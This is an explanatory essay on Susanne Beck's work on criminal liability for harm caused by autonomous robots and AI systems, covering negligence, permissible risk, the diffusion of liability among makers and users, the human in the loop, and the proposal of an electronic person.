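# Susanne Beck on robots and criminal law: negligence, diffusion of liability and the electronic person

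## What is the article about, and what does a reader need to know first?

*Intelligent Agents and Criminal Law: Negligence, Diffusion of Liability and Electronic Personhood* is an article by Susanne Beck, professor of criminal law at Leibniz University Hannover in Germany. It appeared in 2016 in the engineering journal *Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (volume 86, pages 138 to 143). Beck asks who is criminally liable when a machine that decides for itself injures someone, and whether a new legal status for such machines, the "electronic person", would help. An intelligent agent is a robot or program that takes in information and chooses its actions without a human deciding each step. Examples are self-driving cars and software that trades shares on its own. Lawyers often write "robot" for the whole class, as the criminal lawyers Gleß and Weigend point out in their 2014 article *Intelligente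 Agenten und das Strafrecht*, citing Beck as an example.

Beck returned to the subject in a chapter with nearly the same title, published in Hilgendorf and Feldle (2018), *Digitization and the Law*. The article and the chapter overlap heavily. Giannini's thesis *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* contains whole sentences from page 139 of the article, and the same sentences also appear in the chapter.

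In the chapter, Beck argues that the usual tests for negligence work badly for robots, so lawyers should look less at what a person could foresee and more at which risks society has agreed to accept. She also argues that liability spreads over so many people, and over a machine that acts partly on its own, that it becomes almost impossible to identify one individual as criminally responsible. She thinks legislators could create an electronic person without much trouble inside the legal system, but should first think hard about how it would affect ordinary ideas of personhood and responsibility.

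Beck opens the chapter by describing what the new robots can do and surveying public, civil and criminal law. She then discusses negligence, the wider idea of responsibility and possible solutions, the last of which is the electronic person. She gets to negligence sooner in the article. Going by Giannini's page references, she is already discussing both elements of negligence on the second page.

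Her readers there were engineers, who are also possible defendants. In the 2018 chapter, Beck writes that liability for negligence can attach to every stage of making and using a robot, including research and development. In a passage of the article that Giannini quotes, she remarks that most researchers and producers believe they have acted legally once they comply with the existing technical standards, a view that a criminal court may not share.

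### Beck's work and the debate up to 2016

Beck has held her chair since 2013. It covers criminal law, criminal procedure, comparative criminal law and legal philosophy, according to the biography *Susanne Beck* from the ZKM, an arts and media centre in Karlsruhe. She wrote her 2006 doctoral thesis on stem cell research and criminal law. For her habilitation, the second thesis that German universities traditionally expect of a future professor, she studied how criminal responsibility changes when people act in collectives. That second topic leads fairly directly to robots, because many people are involved in building, programming, training and using them.

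Beck has written about robots and law since at least 2009, the date of an article that Gleß and Weigend cite. With Eric Hilgendorf, a criminal lawyer at the University of Würzburg, she edits the book series *Robotik und Recht* ("Robotics and Law"). She edited the first volume, *Jenseits von Mensch und Maschine* ("Beyond Human and Machine"), in 2012, according to a publication list at the University of Frankfurt. The 2018 book is number 15. Number 20, *Digitalisierung, Automatisierung, KI und Recht* (Beck, Kusche and Valerius, 2020), marked ten years of the Würzburg research centre on robot law.

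That centre contributed to a document that did much to bring the electronic person into European policy. In 2012 euRobotics, a project that brought industry and researchers together with European Commission funding, produced a *suggestion* for a green paper on legal issues in robotics. A green paper is a text that the Commission publishes to start a discussion about possible legislation, but this suggestion was never an official Commission document. The Würzburg lawyers helped to develop its proposals, according to *Suggestion for a green paper on the legal framework for robotics* (2013), a short notice from their AI and Robot Law Research Centre. Beck was one of six co-authors of the part on "non-human agents and electronic personhood", so she had helped to put forward the idea of the electronic person before she assessed it in 2016.

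Beck then published a book chapter on the diffusion of legal responsibility in robotics (2014) and an article in *AI & Society* on the difficulty of ascribing responsibility (2015). Also in 2015, she published a German text in a German-Turkish collection. Its title translates as "Intelligent agents and criminal law: negligence, distribution of responsibility, electronic personality", and it is clearly the forerunner of the 2016 article. In March 2016 she covered much of the same material in a lecture at Chuo University in Japan, which appeared in Japanese translation as *ロボット工学と法* ("Robotics and Law", 2016). Lawyers had therefore already seen much of what engineers read in the 2016 article.

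Outside the universities, the topic had become less hypothetical. In the summer of 2015 a robot killed a worker at a Volkswagen plant in Germany, a case Beck cites on the first page of the 2018 chapter. On 31 May 2016 Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, submitted a draft report to the committee. Delvaux (2016), *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, included a status of "electronic persons" among the options for the Commission to explore. The draft dealt with civil law, and so with who should pay for the damage. Gless, Silverman and Weigend noted in an article of the same year on self-driving cars and criminal liability that specialists in private law had many suggestions on that point, including compensation funds and insurance schemes. Beck took up the separate question of who, if anyone, should be punished.

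### Compensation and punishment

Suppose a driver glances at a message on her phone, misses a red light and breaks a cyclist's leg. She may have to pay for the cyclist's treatment and lost wages under civil law, and the state may also convict her under criminal law and fine or imprison her. Hilgendorf makes the same distinction in his own chapter of the 2018 volume, where civil liability is a duty to compensate for damage, while criminal liability means that someone has fulfilled all the elements of an offence and may be convicted and punished.

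Civil and criminal law differ in their aims and in how people can prepare for liability. The driver's insurer will probably pay the cyclist. Civil law can even make people pay when they are not at fault, which lawyers call strict liability. Hilgendorf thinks this has worked well for railways and cars. Beck writes that robot makers can also prepare for civil claims, by buying insurance or paying into a common pool. But nobody can insure against going to prison, and in criminal law, as she puts it, each party answers for its own actions.

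Beck stressed in the Japanese lecture that a criminal court needs clear proof that the defendant's conduct caused the harm, and clear grounds for attribution. Attribution is the legal judgment that a harmful result counts as a particular person's doing, and it requires more than causation. If the cyclist dies in a hospital fire while recovering from his broken leg, the driver is one cause of his death, since he would otherwise have been at home, but a German court would not treat the death as her doing.

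Most crimes require intent, and the driver had none. German law makes negligence a crime only where a statute says so. If she had merely dented a parked car, she would only owe the repair, because no German statute punishes careless damage to property as such. But section 229 of the German Criminal Code covers negligent bodily injury, and section 222 covers negligent killing. Beck singles out these two offences for the makers and users of robots. Hardly any of them will have wanted the machine to hurt someone, so if they are guilty of anything, it will usually be negligence.

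### Negligence, permissible risk and culpability

In German doctrine, a person is negligent if they breached the standard of care and could have foreseen the harm. The standard of care is the conduct one may expect of a reasonable person in the same role.

The driver with the phone was negligent on both counts, because a careful driver watches the road and anyone can see that a driver who doesn't may hit somebody. If either element were missing, she would not be criminally liable for the injury. If she had been driving attentively in a recently inspected car and the brakes had failed, she would have met the standard of care. If she had ignored a noise that any driver would have had checked, but a hidden, unrelated flaw in the steering had caused the accident, she would have been careless about the noise but unable to foresee the steering failure.

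How specific the expectation has to be is open to dispute. Every driver knows that cars injure people, but not which pedestrian will step off the kerb or when. The question seldom causes much trouble with ordinary cars, but it causes a great deal with intelligent agents.

Another legal concept, permissible risk (Beck also writes "admissible risk"), keeps the law of negligence from making ordinary activities criminal. A permissible risk is a danger that society accepts because the activity that creates it is useful. Legislators could prevent nearly all road deaths by banning cars, but they accept that some people will die because people value getting about. A sober driver who keeps to the speed limit and watches the road may still hit a pedestrian who stumbles in front of her. Everybody knew that injuries like this would happen to someone, but she has committed no crime, because she stayed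 within the accepted risk.

In the magazine article *What happens if a chatbot instigates a murder?* in *Horizons*, Beck compares robots with road traffic and nuclear power stations, which people regard as useful enough to put up with the danger. Drivers have a highway code that covers most of what counts as acceptable driving. Robots had no clear equivalent when Beck lectured in Japan in March 2016, and it was uncertain when someone who built or used one went beyond the permissible risk. She expected that uncertainty to make people in the field hold back for fear of punishment.

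Even a person who has broken the standard of care and caused foreseeable harm may escape punishment, because German law also requires culpability, or personal blameworthiness. Giannini quotes the classic statement of this idea, from a 1952 decision of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court. The judges held that blame rests on the human capacity for free and responsible moral choice, which enables a person to choose right over wrong. If a driver runs the same red light and breaks the same leg, but an acute psychosis prevents him from understanding that what he is doing is wrong, the court may send him to a psychiatric hospital but cannot punish him.

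Because criminal punishment requires culpability, a court cannot convict someone simply because a victim deserves an answer and that person is available to prosecute. The same requirement makes it hard to see how a court could punish a robot.

### Machines that learn

All these rules developed for people using fairly predictable things. The owner of a factory with an ordinary stamping press knows what the press will do, since it does the same thing several thousand times a day. If he removes the guard to speed up production and a worker loses a finger, he could have foreseen the injury. An inspector can examine the press the next morning and explain what happened.

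The machines Beck has in mind differ on both points. She explains in the 2018 chapter that nobody can write detailed orders in advance for every situation a care robot or a self-driving car will meet, so engineers build machines that learn and adapt, for instance to a user's way of speaking or eating habits. The programmer then cannot predict how the machine will act in a particular situation, and afterwards it is almost impossible to reconstruct why it acted as it did. Beck uses "autonomous" to mean only that the machine has some room for decisions, so the term doesn't depend on any view about machine consciousness.

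The Japanese lecture gives more detail on why robots are unpredictable. A robot keeps changing after it is sold, because its user gives it information and teaches it new abilities, and it also learns by itself. By the time it causes an accident, it may be very different from when it left the factory. Robots will also exchange information over networks, so a mistake can spread from one to another. Delvaux's draft report similarly describes robots that learn from their own experience and behave in ways nobody foresaw.

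This kind of unpredictability weakens foreseeability. The factory owner who replaces his press with a learning robot can foresee in general that it may hurt someone, but not that it will swing its arm to the left at a particular moment because of something it learned the week before.

The difficulty of reconstructing what happened makes it hard to prove who was at fault. Beck's example in the lecture is a household robot that misjudges a situation and sets fire to the home it works in. The hardware or software may have been defective, the programming may have been wrong, the user may have entered false information, or the robot may have reached a bad "decision" with nothing broken. Without a recorder on board, like the black box in an aircraft, investigators will usually struggle to tell which it was. Deep learning, which trains networks of simple computing units on large amounts of data,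 adds to the difficulty because people cannot retrace even the learning process, as Beck wrote in 2020 in *Die Diffusion strafrechtlicher Verantwortlichkeit durch Digitalisierung und Lernende Systeme*. For civil cases, legislators can ease the problem by shifting the burden of proof to the manufacturer, as German product liability law already does in part. A prosecutor has no such help and cannot show whose carelessness started the fire without showing what started it.

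## When is someone negligent for harm done by a machine that decides for itself?

In her 2020 article, Beck describes an accident that is useful for testing her views on negligence. A taxi driver relies on his self-driving car and watches a film. The car's sensors do not react to a white lorry standing across the road with the sun shining on its tarpaulin. The car hits the lorry, bounces off and seriously injures a pedestrian on the pavement. The registration authority had inspected the car before delivery, and the programmer had never thought of such a possibility.

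Beck leaves the case undecided. The driver seems the obvious suspect, and his guilt depends on how much one can ask of a "human in the loop", a person who must supervise or confirm a machine's decisions. The programmer, who is closer to Beck's readers in 2016, is a harder case. A court could convict the programmer of negligent bodily injury only if she fell short of the standard of care and could have foreseen the harm.

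### Technical standards and the standard of care

To decide what care a reasonable programmer takes, a court would probably look first at technical standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its German counterpart DIN publish rules for building and testing products, and German courts treat these as an indication of what careful people in a trade do. In her 2018 chapter in Hilgendorf and Feldle, Beck argues that such standards are less help with robots. She lists only four in a footnote, including standards for industrial robots and for personal care robots. The machines are still in development, and nobody knows much about their risks. Whoever writes a standard must also make the largely non-technical decision of which risks are too high.

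If no standard covers the situation, the court must ask how a rational person would have acted to avoid the damage. Beck thinks this helps little in a field as complex as robotics. She seems to have made a similar point in a 2016 article. Kızılırmak's Würzburg doctoral thesis, *Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), cites page 139 of that article for the view that what a prudent expert would do remains hypothetical in such fields.

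Beck also distrusts the interests behind the standards. She quotes DIN's description of them as "strategic instruments in competition" and cites a 1987 article by Gusy, which found that the market leader's interests come before those of other firms, and private interests before public ones. That article long predates the robots, so it is thin evidence about robot standards, but her main objection does not depend on it. She thinks criminal law also serves to confirm society's sense of which conduct is unacceptable, so danger alone is not enough for punishment. The defendant must have broken a rule that every member of society could in theory accept. A rule that mainly serves one group does not qualify, and in 2020 she gives companies' internal guidelines as an example.

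A programmer can therefore comply with every standard and still be negligent. Suppose a standard required her to test the sensors in rain and darkness but not in low sun, and she knew that glare was a problem. Her compliance would count in her favour, but in Beck's view, someone who has recognised that a rule falls short of what society expects can still be liable.

Beck nevertheless gives the standards some weight. Society depends on research, business and the health system, and she thinks it would be inconsistent to rely on them while rejecting the rules by which they work. A standard can still have value even if the manufacturers who helped to write it had their profits in mind. A court should disregard a standard when commercial interests outweigh those of society clearly enough, but Beck admits that it is difficult to say when that point is reached. She suggests that lawyers might have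 to help the standards bodies make their procedures and assumptions more defensible.

An engineer who trusted the standards may have another defence. Under German law, a person is not culpable if she did not realise that her conduct was unlawful and could not have avoided that mistake. Beck argues in the 2018 chapter that this can also rule out liability for negligence, even though the person was careless. She is thinking mainly of researchers and programmers, who do not profit directly from the robot's use and whose colleagues are convinced that meeting the standards is enough.

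This probably wouldn't help many engineers. A programmer at a large car maker could have asked its legal department, and anyone who had read Beck's article in *Robotics and Autonomous Systems* would have trouble claiming that they could not have known better.

### How much must the programmer have foreseen?

Foreseeability is also a problem. Beck writes in the 2018 chapter that the more autonomous and dangerous a machine is, the easier it is to foresee in general that it will hurt someone, but the harder it is to foresee how.

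If general foresight is enough, the programmer could have foreseen harm on the day she took the job, and so could all her colleagues, however careful they were. They would be negligent only if they also fell short of the standard of care. But the law expects people not to do things they can foresee may injure others, so releasing the car at all begins to look careless. Beck warned in 2020 that this could leave people unable to act, since such systems are certain to injure or kill someone eventually. Almost everyone who made or used one would risk prosecution.

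If the foresight has to be specific, the programmer would be negligent only if she could have foreseen something like a pale tarpaulin in bright sunlight. Never having thought of it would be no defence, because the test is what she could have foreseen. But the maker of a machine that learns could nearly always say truthfully that nobody could have known, so hardly anyone would be liable. Oddly, the law would also reward makers for understanding their own product less, because that would make them safer from prosecution.

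In 2018 Beck asks which of the two it should be and leaves the question open. In 2020 she still does not choose, but she suggests that courts consider how probable, serious and concrete the harm was in the individual case.

Gless, Silverman and Weigend (2016), in *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?*, start from a broad view of negligence. They argue that the unpredictability of robots gives their makers and users a duty to be careful, and is no excuse. They compare this to a zoo manager who lets a tiger out of its cage. When it kills people in the street, he cannot defend himself by saying that tigers are wild animals and beyond anyone's control, because that is why he should have kept it locked up.

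This rules out the defence that the machine acted on its own. But the comparison is a little unfair to the programmer, because a self-driving car may prevent accidents that human drivers would have caused, while a tiger in the street benefits nobody. Gless and colleagues recognise this, pointing out that 3,377 people died on German roads in 2014, mostly through human error. They go on to limit the liability that the tiger comparison seems to imply.

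Kızılırmak also uses the example of a tiger, but focuses on what one can expect it to do. It may attack a few passers-by, but it is unlikely to bite a hundred people at once or cause a plague. By this test, a person can foresee the typical risks of what she releases and need not foresee the details. Hitting someone is a typical risk of a self-driving car. It would be atypical for the car's software to malfunction and break into a bank's computer system, and nobody could be expected to foresee that without special knowledge.

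This test is unfavourable to the programmer. Kızılırmak uses a white truck against a brightly lit sky as an example of a detail that may be unforeseeable without ruling out negligence. The example comes from a 2016 crash in the United States that killed a Tesla driver, and Beck's case closely resembles that crash. Kızılırmak cites Beck's 2016 article (p. 139), among other works, for the view that the general likelihood of harm matters most, but Beck leaves the point open in the 2018 chapter.

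According to Kızılırmak, German courts usually require only that the defendant could foresee the final result, not the steps leading to it, unless the chain of events was so unusual that nobody could have expected it. Engineers therefore have some reason to worry, since current practice is closer to the option that puts nearly all of them at risk.

What counts as typical also changes over time. In 2015 a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea sucked up the hair of a woman asleep on the floor. Kızılırmak thinks it may have been unreasonable to expect makers to guard against this before it happened, but they must do so now. A court should judge the programmer by what she could have known when she did her work, and Kızılırmak warns against hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as predictable once it has occurred.

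The date of the taxi accident therefore matters a great deal. A programmer who finished her work in early 2016 might plausibly say that nobody had thought of pale lorries in bright light. By 2020 the Tesla crash was well known, and a programmer who followed her field would have thought of them. Kızılırmak also expects manufacturers to research dangers they do not yet know about, so failing to think of a danger is a weak excuse at any date.

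The criminal lawyer Gerhard Seher, in his chapter in Gless and Seelmann (2016), *Intelligente Agenten und das Recht*, takes a stricter view of what the prosecution must show. He accepts that general foresight is enough for attribution, because people know that learning machines occasionally do harmful things, so a maker cannot dismiss the accident as a freak event. For negligence, however, he requires that the defendant was able to foresee that her particular lapse of care would lead to the specific harm.

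Suppose the programmer skipped the tests in low sun to meet a deadline. She could have foreseen that the car might then miss an obstacle and hit somebody, so she may be negligent. But if her only lapse was sloppy code for the parking system, she could not have foreseen that it would lead to this accident, even if she knew that self-driving cars sometimes injure people. Seher adds that there must be a link between the lapse and the harm, and that the prosecution must be able to prove it. If the tests in low sun would not have revealed the fault, skipping them made no difference.

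Seher does not explain how concrete the harm has to be. If he means a pedestrian struck by a car rebounding from a lorry, practically nobody could have foreseen it. If he means something less specific, his test is probably the most workable answer to Beck's question, because it separates careless makers from careful ones. Everyone can foresee harm in general and nobody can foresee every detail, so neither of those standards would separate them. His test still requires the court to identify the lapse, which is often difficult when the machine has been learning.

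### Permissible risk

Beck would rely less on foreseeability and more on permissible risk and "social adequacy", meaning whether society regards an action as acceptable. In the 2018 chapter she proposes that society should negotiate, for each area of life, whether people may use robots and under what conditions. Instead of showing that she could not have known about the tarpaulin, the programmer would have to show only that she took no greater risk than society had agreed to.

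Beck expects this to restrict the use of criminal law, and she thinks it should, because fear of punishment might deprive society of useful machines. But in 2020 she added that makers must not become careless or impose intolerable risks on people who have nothing to do with the machine.

The 2020 article also says that when society sets the limit on risk, it should consider how useful the system is, who profits from it, how well the people involved can control it, and whether they have used every conceivable means of reducing the risk. If only people who have chosen to take part can get hurt, the limit is the risk they have accepted, but if the machine endangers bystanders, the limit is lower and society as a whole has to set it. Once society has accepted some danger to bystanders, however, it cannot demand disproportionate safeguards from makers and users.

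The pedestrian had not ordered a taxi or agreed to anything, so the stricter limit applies. Had the accident injured only the driver, the programmer would be in a better position, because the driver chose to rely on the car. Beck remarked in 2018, however, that a taxi driver's job may depend on using such a machine, so he may not have had much choice. The benefits of self-driving taxis also count in the programmer's favour, particularly if these taxis have fewer accidents than ordinary ones. The programmer has no control over the car once it is on the road, so her liability depends on what she did beforehand.

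The means of reducing the risk would probably decide the case. If another type of sensor or a few weeks of testing in low sun would have fixed the problem at reasonable cost, the programmer went beyond the permissible risk. Nobody can use "every conceivable means", so one has to read that factor together with Beck's rule against disproportionate safeguards. If the programmer had taken every reasonable precaution known at the time, the court should acquit her, even though she knew that cars like hers would one day hurt someone. Beck told Horizons that she has no problem with the idea that nobody may be punished for such an accident.

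Beck explains how society should set the limit, but not where it lies. In 2020 she wrote that society had yet to develop a measure of permissible risk for bystanders, so the programmer had no settled limit to comply with.

Seher suggests, more practically, that a licensing authority should decide. He expects legislators to introduce licences for intelligent agents, as they did for cars and drivers, and he mentions rules for self-driving cars that California had just proposed. Criminal courts would then adopt the permission that the authority had given. A maker who held a licence and followed its rules would not be punishable for harm the machine then caused. In Beck's example the registration authority had inspected the taxi, so under such a system the programmer would have a good defence if she and her employer had kept to the conditions. Seher adds that in ordinary driving the permission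 lasts only while there are no signs of a concrete danger to others. The same limit should presumably apply to the programmer.

Gless and colleagues are more specific. They propose limiting makers' duty of care, at least for some robots, to using the best available knowledge and technology in manufacturing, programming, testing and monitoring. If a robot then causes harm because of something it has learned, they would attribute the harm to society, which has agreed to live with the remaining risk. They considered treating the risk as a legal justification instead, but thought it would be hard to explain to the victim that the harm was justified.

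The limit they propose is still demanding, especially after the sale. If a new self-driving car malfunctions a few times for unknown reasons, its producer has to investigate, and has to take the car off the market if reprogramming does not solve the problem. Anyone responsible who fails to act may be liable for negligent or even intentional injury. So if the programmer had put aside a customer's report, made a month before the accident, that the taxi had overlooked another pale lorry, her tests before the sale would no longer protect her.

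Gless and colleagues also want the standard to vary with the machine's social value. They would be stricter with a toy than with a self-driving car, because a toy offers less benefit to justify the danger. This is very close to Beck's first factor. The main difference is that they accept broad foreseeability and limit liability through the duty of care, while Beck would rather give foreseeability a smaller role.

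Legislators have begun to settle some of these questions. Section 1b of the German Road Traffic Act limits a driver's duties while a highly or fully automated system is driving. Kızılırmak explains that the driver must monitor the system and take over when necessary, but does not have to concentrate as hard as someone driving an ordinary car. This provision helps to define the driver's duties but does little to define those of the programmer.

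The EU's AI Act may eventually do more to define the care expected of makers. It sorts AI systems by risk and imposes duties accordingly. Kızılırmak examines the Act as a source of duties of care, and treats compliance with norms of conduct as a sign that someone has been careful. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for makers of high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review (2026). The Act has the democratic legitimacy that Beck finds lacking in technical standards. But it leaves much of the technical detail to European standards bodies, so her doubts about whose interests such standards serve would still apply.

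## How can harm occur for which nobody is liable?

A court may know what care everyone owed and still find nobody to convict. Beck calls this diffusion of liability, because responsibility spreads over many people and a machine. Beck's 2018 chapter lists the producer, programmer, seller and user as possible defendants, and in 2020 Beck added the researcher.

Beck regards the machine's part in decisions as new, and much more important than the number of people involved. Many people influence how a robot turns out, but she writes that this hardly differs from the production of other devices or from other things people do collectively. When a person makes a decision with a machine's help, the machine's programming, its training and what it has learned from its mistakes all go into that decision. It is hard to attribute the harm to that person when nobody can separate the person's share of the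 decision from the machine's.

Nobody may be liable, too, when a mistake can't be proved, as with the household robot that sets fire to a home. Beck expects provable mistakes to be the exception. She attributes this to machines that learn, although ordinary products have caused similar problems of proof.

### Many hands

The familiar part of the difficulty is "the problem of many hands", a phrase that goes back to a 1980 article by the political theorist Dennis Thompson. Kızılırmak imagines a self-driving car that crashes for several reasons. The people who labelled its training data made mistakes, a programmer was careless, a sensor had a mechanical defect, and the board cared more about quick profits than thorough evaluation.

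German courts deal with shared work partly through the principle of reliance. Anyone who follows the rules may assume others will follow them too, unless there are clear signs that they won't. The principle comes from road traffic, where a driver with right of way need not stop at every junction in case somebody ignores the sign. In 1979 the Federal Court of Justice applied it to the operating theatre, where an anaesthetist may rely on the surgeon to coordinate their work properly. Kızılırmak applies it to car makers. A company that buys chips from a supplier may assume they are sound if it has tested them reasonably, but it would breach its duty of care if it sold the car without any inspection.

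Kızılırmak argues that dividing up the work in a company multiplies responsibility rather than diffusing it, even though people may trust each other to do their part. A manager may trust her staff only if she has chosen, instructed and supervised them properly. If several people were careless, each is liable for his own negligence and cannot excuse it by blaming the others. He cites the Federal Court's *Lederspray* judgment, on a leather spray that made its users ill. The directors remained responsible for the whole company, however they had divided up the departments. Nobody had identified the harmful substance, but customers' complaints had given the directors enough reason to act. An untraceable error therefore need not lead to an acquittal if there were warnings beforehand.

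The involvement of many people does not by itself create a gap in liability, and Beck seems right to treat it as a familiar problem. For Kızılırmak, the main difficulty arises when nobody has individually breached a duty but their contributions together cause harm. He also thinks it becomes nearly impossible to identify those responsible once a system continues learning after its release. Open-source software makes the problem worse, because contributors work independently with no structured division of labour, whereas a company can look up which of its developers wrote a faulty line of code. Kızılırmak would therefore let developers rely less on each other's work, and he suggests that whoever uses the finished system should review all of it, which is a lot to ask of a small firm.

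### The radiologist

Beck's slides for a 2018 lecture, *Intelligent Agents and the Law*, give an example that combines all these difficulties. A radiologist chooses a diagnosis from the suggestions of an AI program. The diagnosis is wrong, and the patient suffers bodily harm from the wrong therapy. The program had not suggested the right diagnosis because its data on that condition were biased and mostly wrong, and nobody can find out why. The radiologist might have thought of the right diagnosis without the program, since it is part of her everyday practice, but it didn't occur to her.

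Beck lists the programmer, the producer, the clinic, the doctor, insurers and society as candidates for responsibility. She does not say in the slides what could be proved in court against each, but we can work it out from the rules above.

Although the people who supplied the data look guiltiest, a prosecutor could prove only that the data were bad, not that anyone had been careless, because nobody knows how the errors got in. A technician may have mislabelled some scans, or the data may have come from old records in which doctors had often missed the condition, and whoever collected them had no reason to be suspicious.

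The programmer may have written faultless code. Under the principle of reliance, she could assume her colleagues had delivered sound data unless she saw signs of a problem. A researcher who only developed the general method, or a seller who passed on the finished program, had even less to do with the mistake.

The producer's staff are in a weaker position. They did not have to check every scan, any more than a car maker has to check every chip, but they had to test the program before releasing it. A trial on patients known to have the condition would probably have exposed the fault. The prosecutor would not need to know why the data were bad to show that nobody had run such a trial. If the staff did run one and the program passed, they have probably done what the law requires.

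The clinic's managers had to choose the program sensibly and instruct their doctors in its use. They would be at fault if they had ignored a warning from the producer or left the radiologists too little time to look beyond the program's suggestions, but nothing in Beck's example indicates that they did either.

The last person who might be liable is the radiologist, and the evidence against her is the strongest. She saw the scan and missed something she deals with routinely. Beck notes that the standard of care in medicine is high because so much is at stake. Kızılırmak thinks doctors should not follow a program's recommendations blindly and should remain ultimately responsible. A prosecutor would probably start with her, although the problem began in the data.

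Even in this case, a conviction is not certain. The radiologist only might have found the right diagnosis without the program, and a German court must acquit her if it has reasonable doubt that proper care would have prevented the harm to the patient. Beck also asks whether doctors may sometimes be obliged to use such programs. If this radiologist was obliged to, she could not have avoided the program's influence by refusing to use it.

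### The human in the loop

Some lawyers conclude that whoever approves or supervises a machine's decisions should be liable for the consequences, but Beck thinks this defeats the purpose of the machine. People use it because they have too little information or decide too slowly, and because they want to hand over some of the work. If they are liable for every mistake, they have to check everything and might as well do the job themselves. The driver of a self-driving car would have to concentrate all the time, which is even harder after an hour with nothing to do.

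Beck would accept this loss if it were fair to blame the person, but she thinks it usually isn't. The human may be there only for show. She mentions Facebook staff who have three seconds to decide, without any context, whether a post is hate speech. She also cites estimates that a driver who is only supervising the car needs between 6 and 26 seconds to take over in an emergency. At 100 kilometres an hour, the car covers roughly 170 to 720 metres in that time. The estimates come from a 2017 report on the German news site Zeit Online, so they are not precise, but even 6 seconds is too long for most traffic situations.

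Punishing such a person would make her a scapegoat, and Beck asks in the lecture whether we want that. She answers that applying the existing legal concepts to the human in the loop will, in many cases, be the wrong solution. Kızılırmak shares her worry, pointing out that nobody has a duty to do the impossible and warning that drivers may take the blame while manufacturers escape it.

Some drivers deserve the blame, though. In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot ran into a signal trailer at a construction site in Switzerland while its driver was distracted by his phone. He blamed the autopilot, but according to Kızılırmak, the court found him grossly negligent because the site was clearly visible and he had been inattentive for at least 20 seconds. Beck's point about takeover times would not have helped him, since he was supposed to be watching the road the whole time.

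In 2020 Beck proposed that the harder it is for a person, psychologically and physically, to decide against the machine, the weaker the case for attributing the result to that person. If the person keeps meaningful control, the result is still attributable to them. Beck says that short reaction times and suggestions whose reasons nobody can see reduce a person's room for decision. She recommends examining different forms of cooperation between people and machines to find out when a person is really in control.

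The rule works well for the driver who has two seconds to react, but it helps less with the radiologist. Nothing physical stopped her from writing down another diagnosis, and Beck does not say that she was short of time. But the program left out the right diagnosis, so she had no suggestion to overrule and never decided for or against the program on this point. A careful doctor may notice an absurd suggestion, but an omission is much harder to notice. A court that applied Beck's rule would have to decide whether steering someone's attention counts as making it hard to disagree. I would be surprised if Beck meant to exclude it, since she also says that a machine's suggestions bias its users.

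The radiologist might also argue that she was entitled to rely on the program, just as an anaesthetist relies on a surgeon. Kızılırmak reports that some lawyers, including Hilgendorf, would extend the principle of reliance to machines as long as there are no signs of a malfunction. Kızılırmak himself finds this difficult for the time being, because users have a duty to check that such systems work properly. He also cites Beck, in a 2020 text, among those who doubt whether machines fit the expectations people have of one another. Beck's case for leniency therefore rests on attribution and does not require treating the machine as a trustworthy colleague.

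### Harm without punishment

If the producer tested the program properly and the radiologist had too little control, nobody is criminally liable for the patient's injury. Beck accepts this, as society does with road traffic and nuclear power. She told Horizons that victims should still receive compensation, and she wants clear civil liability rules to ensure it. Legislators would have to provide those rules, and in the 2018 lecture she warned that some areas might end up without even financial liability.

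The legal philosopher John Danaher doubts that compensation is enough. He argues in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* that people who suffer harm look for a culpable wrongdoer who deserves punishment. As robots cause more of the harm, they will often find nobody. The robot lacks the mental capacities for blame, and its makers neither intended the harm nor recklessly ignored the danger. In a large team, each member also deserves only a small part of any blame. Danaher calls this a "retribution gap". He thinks legislators can close a compensation gap fairly easily, with strict liability or insurance funds, but strict liability does not make anyone deserve punishment.

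The gap he describes is somewhat wider than the one in German law. He thinks ordinary negligence does not justify retribution, whereas a German court can convict someone of negligent bodily injury without finding gross negligence. But he and Beck still disagree about cases where everyone was careful.

Danaher relies on psychological experiments, especially work by Carlsmith and Darley, in which people chose punishments according to how blameworthy the offender was, even when they claimed to care more about deterrence. These experiments are decent evidence that people want offenders to get what they deserve, but weaker evidence that people will insist on finding an offender when a machine has failed and no person did anything wrong. The Swiss legal scholar Monika Simmler, who was still running her study at the time, told Horizons that she expected people to want to punish the human less as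 the machine took more control.

One could also object that there is no gap, since nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. Danaher concedes this as far as desert goes, but he worries about what people will do when they want to blame someone and cannot. They may pick a scapegoat, or lose trust in the courts and, at worst, take the law into their own hands. The danger of scapegoating supports Beck's view of the human in the loop, but also makes her solution harder to carry out, because the pressure to convict the radiologist will be greatest when there is nobody else to convict.

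Beck's 2020 article contains a partial reply to Danaher, though it does not mention him. She admits that a serious injury can shake people's trust in the law, and that neither compensation nor better regulation will fully restore it. A conviction shows the public, more forcefully than civil law can, that a norm still holds. If criminal law withdraws, she wants something else to serve this purpose and suggests looking to governance or morality, but she does not say what it would be. She also considers making people liable for creating dangerous situations, or because of their interests or positions of power, but leaves such a reform to the legislature.

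Kızılırmak offers no way to convict an individual when everyone has been careful, and his theory of permissible risk leads to the same result as Beck's. But in his suggestions for future legislation, he discusses making the marketing of dangerous products an endangerment offence. Prosecutors would then have less need to trace a particular injury to a particular mistake, though they would still have to show that someone did wrong in releasing the product.

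Another possibility is to punish the company, which Weigend discusses alongside the punishment of robots in *Forms of Robot Liability*. A company can be held responsible for a failure that no single employee committed, so this would suit the problem of many hands. But it might not satisfy the public. Danaher recalls that after the 2008 financial crisis, many people wanted individual bankers punished and did not think fines for the banks were enough.

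## Would an electronic person close the gap?

Someone injured by a machine may have nobody to sue. Making the machine an electronic person would give her a defendant. The machine would hold assets and bear liability, somewhat as a company does.

In her lecture in Japan, Beck develops the comparison with companies. The law decides which groups of people count as legal persons and treats them like human beings only in some respects. A company can owe damages, for instance, but cannot marry. Its owners do not have to answer personally for all the harm it does. Beck thinks legislators could do something similar for machines that make their own decisions and deal with people, whether by concluding contracts or injuring somebody. An electronic person would have only a few rights and duties. It would combine the civil liability of makers, sellers and users, and a court would order it to pay out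 of its own capital.

In the same lecture, Beck offers a simpler solution for contracts. If a program buys shares for its user, she finds it very convincing to treat the user like someone who has signed a blank form and let another person fill it in. The purchase then binds the user, so there is no need for a new legal person. The case for the electronic person therefore rests mainly on injuries.

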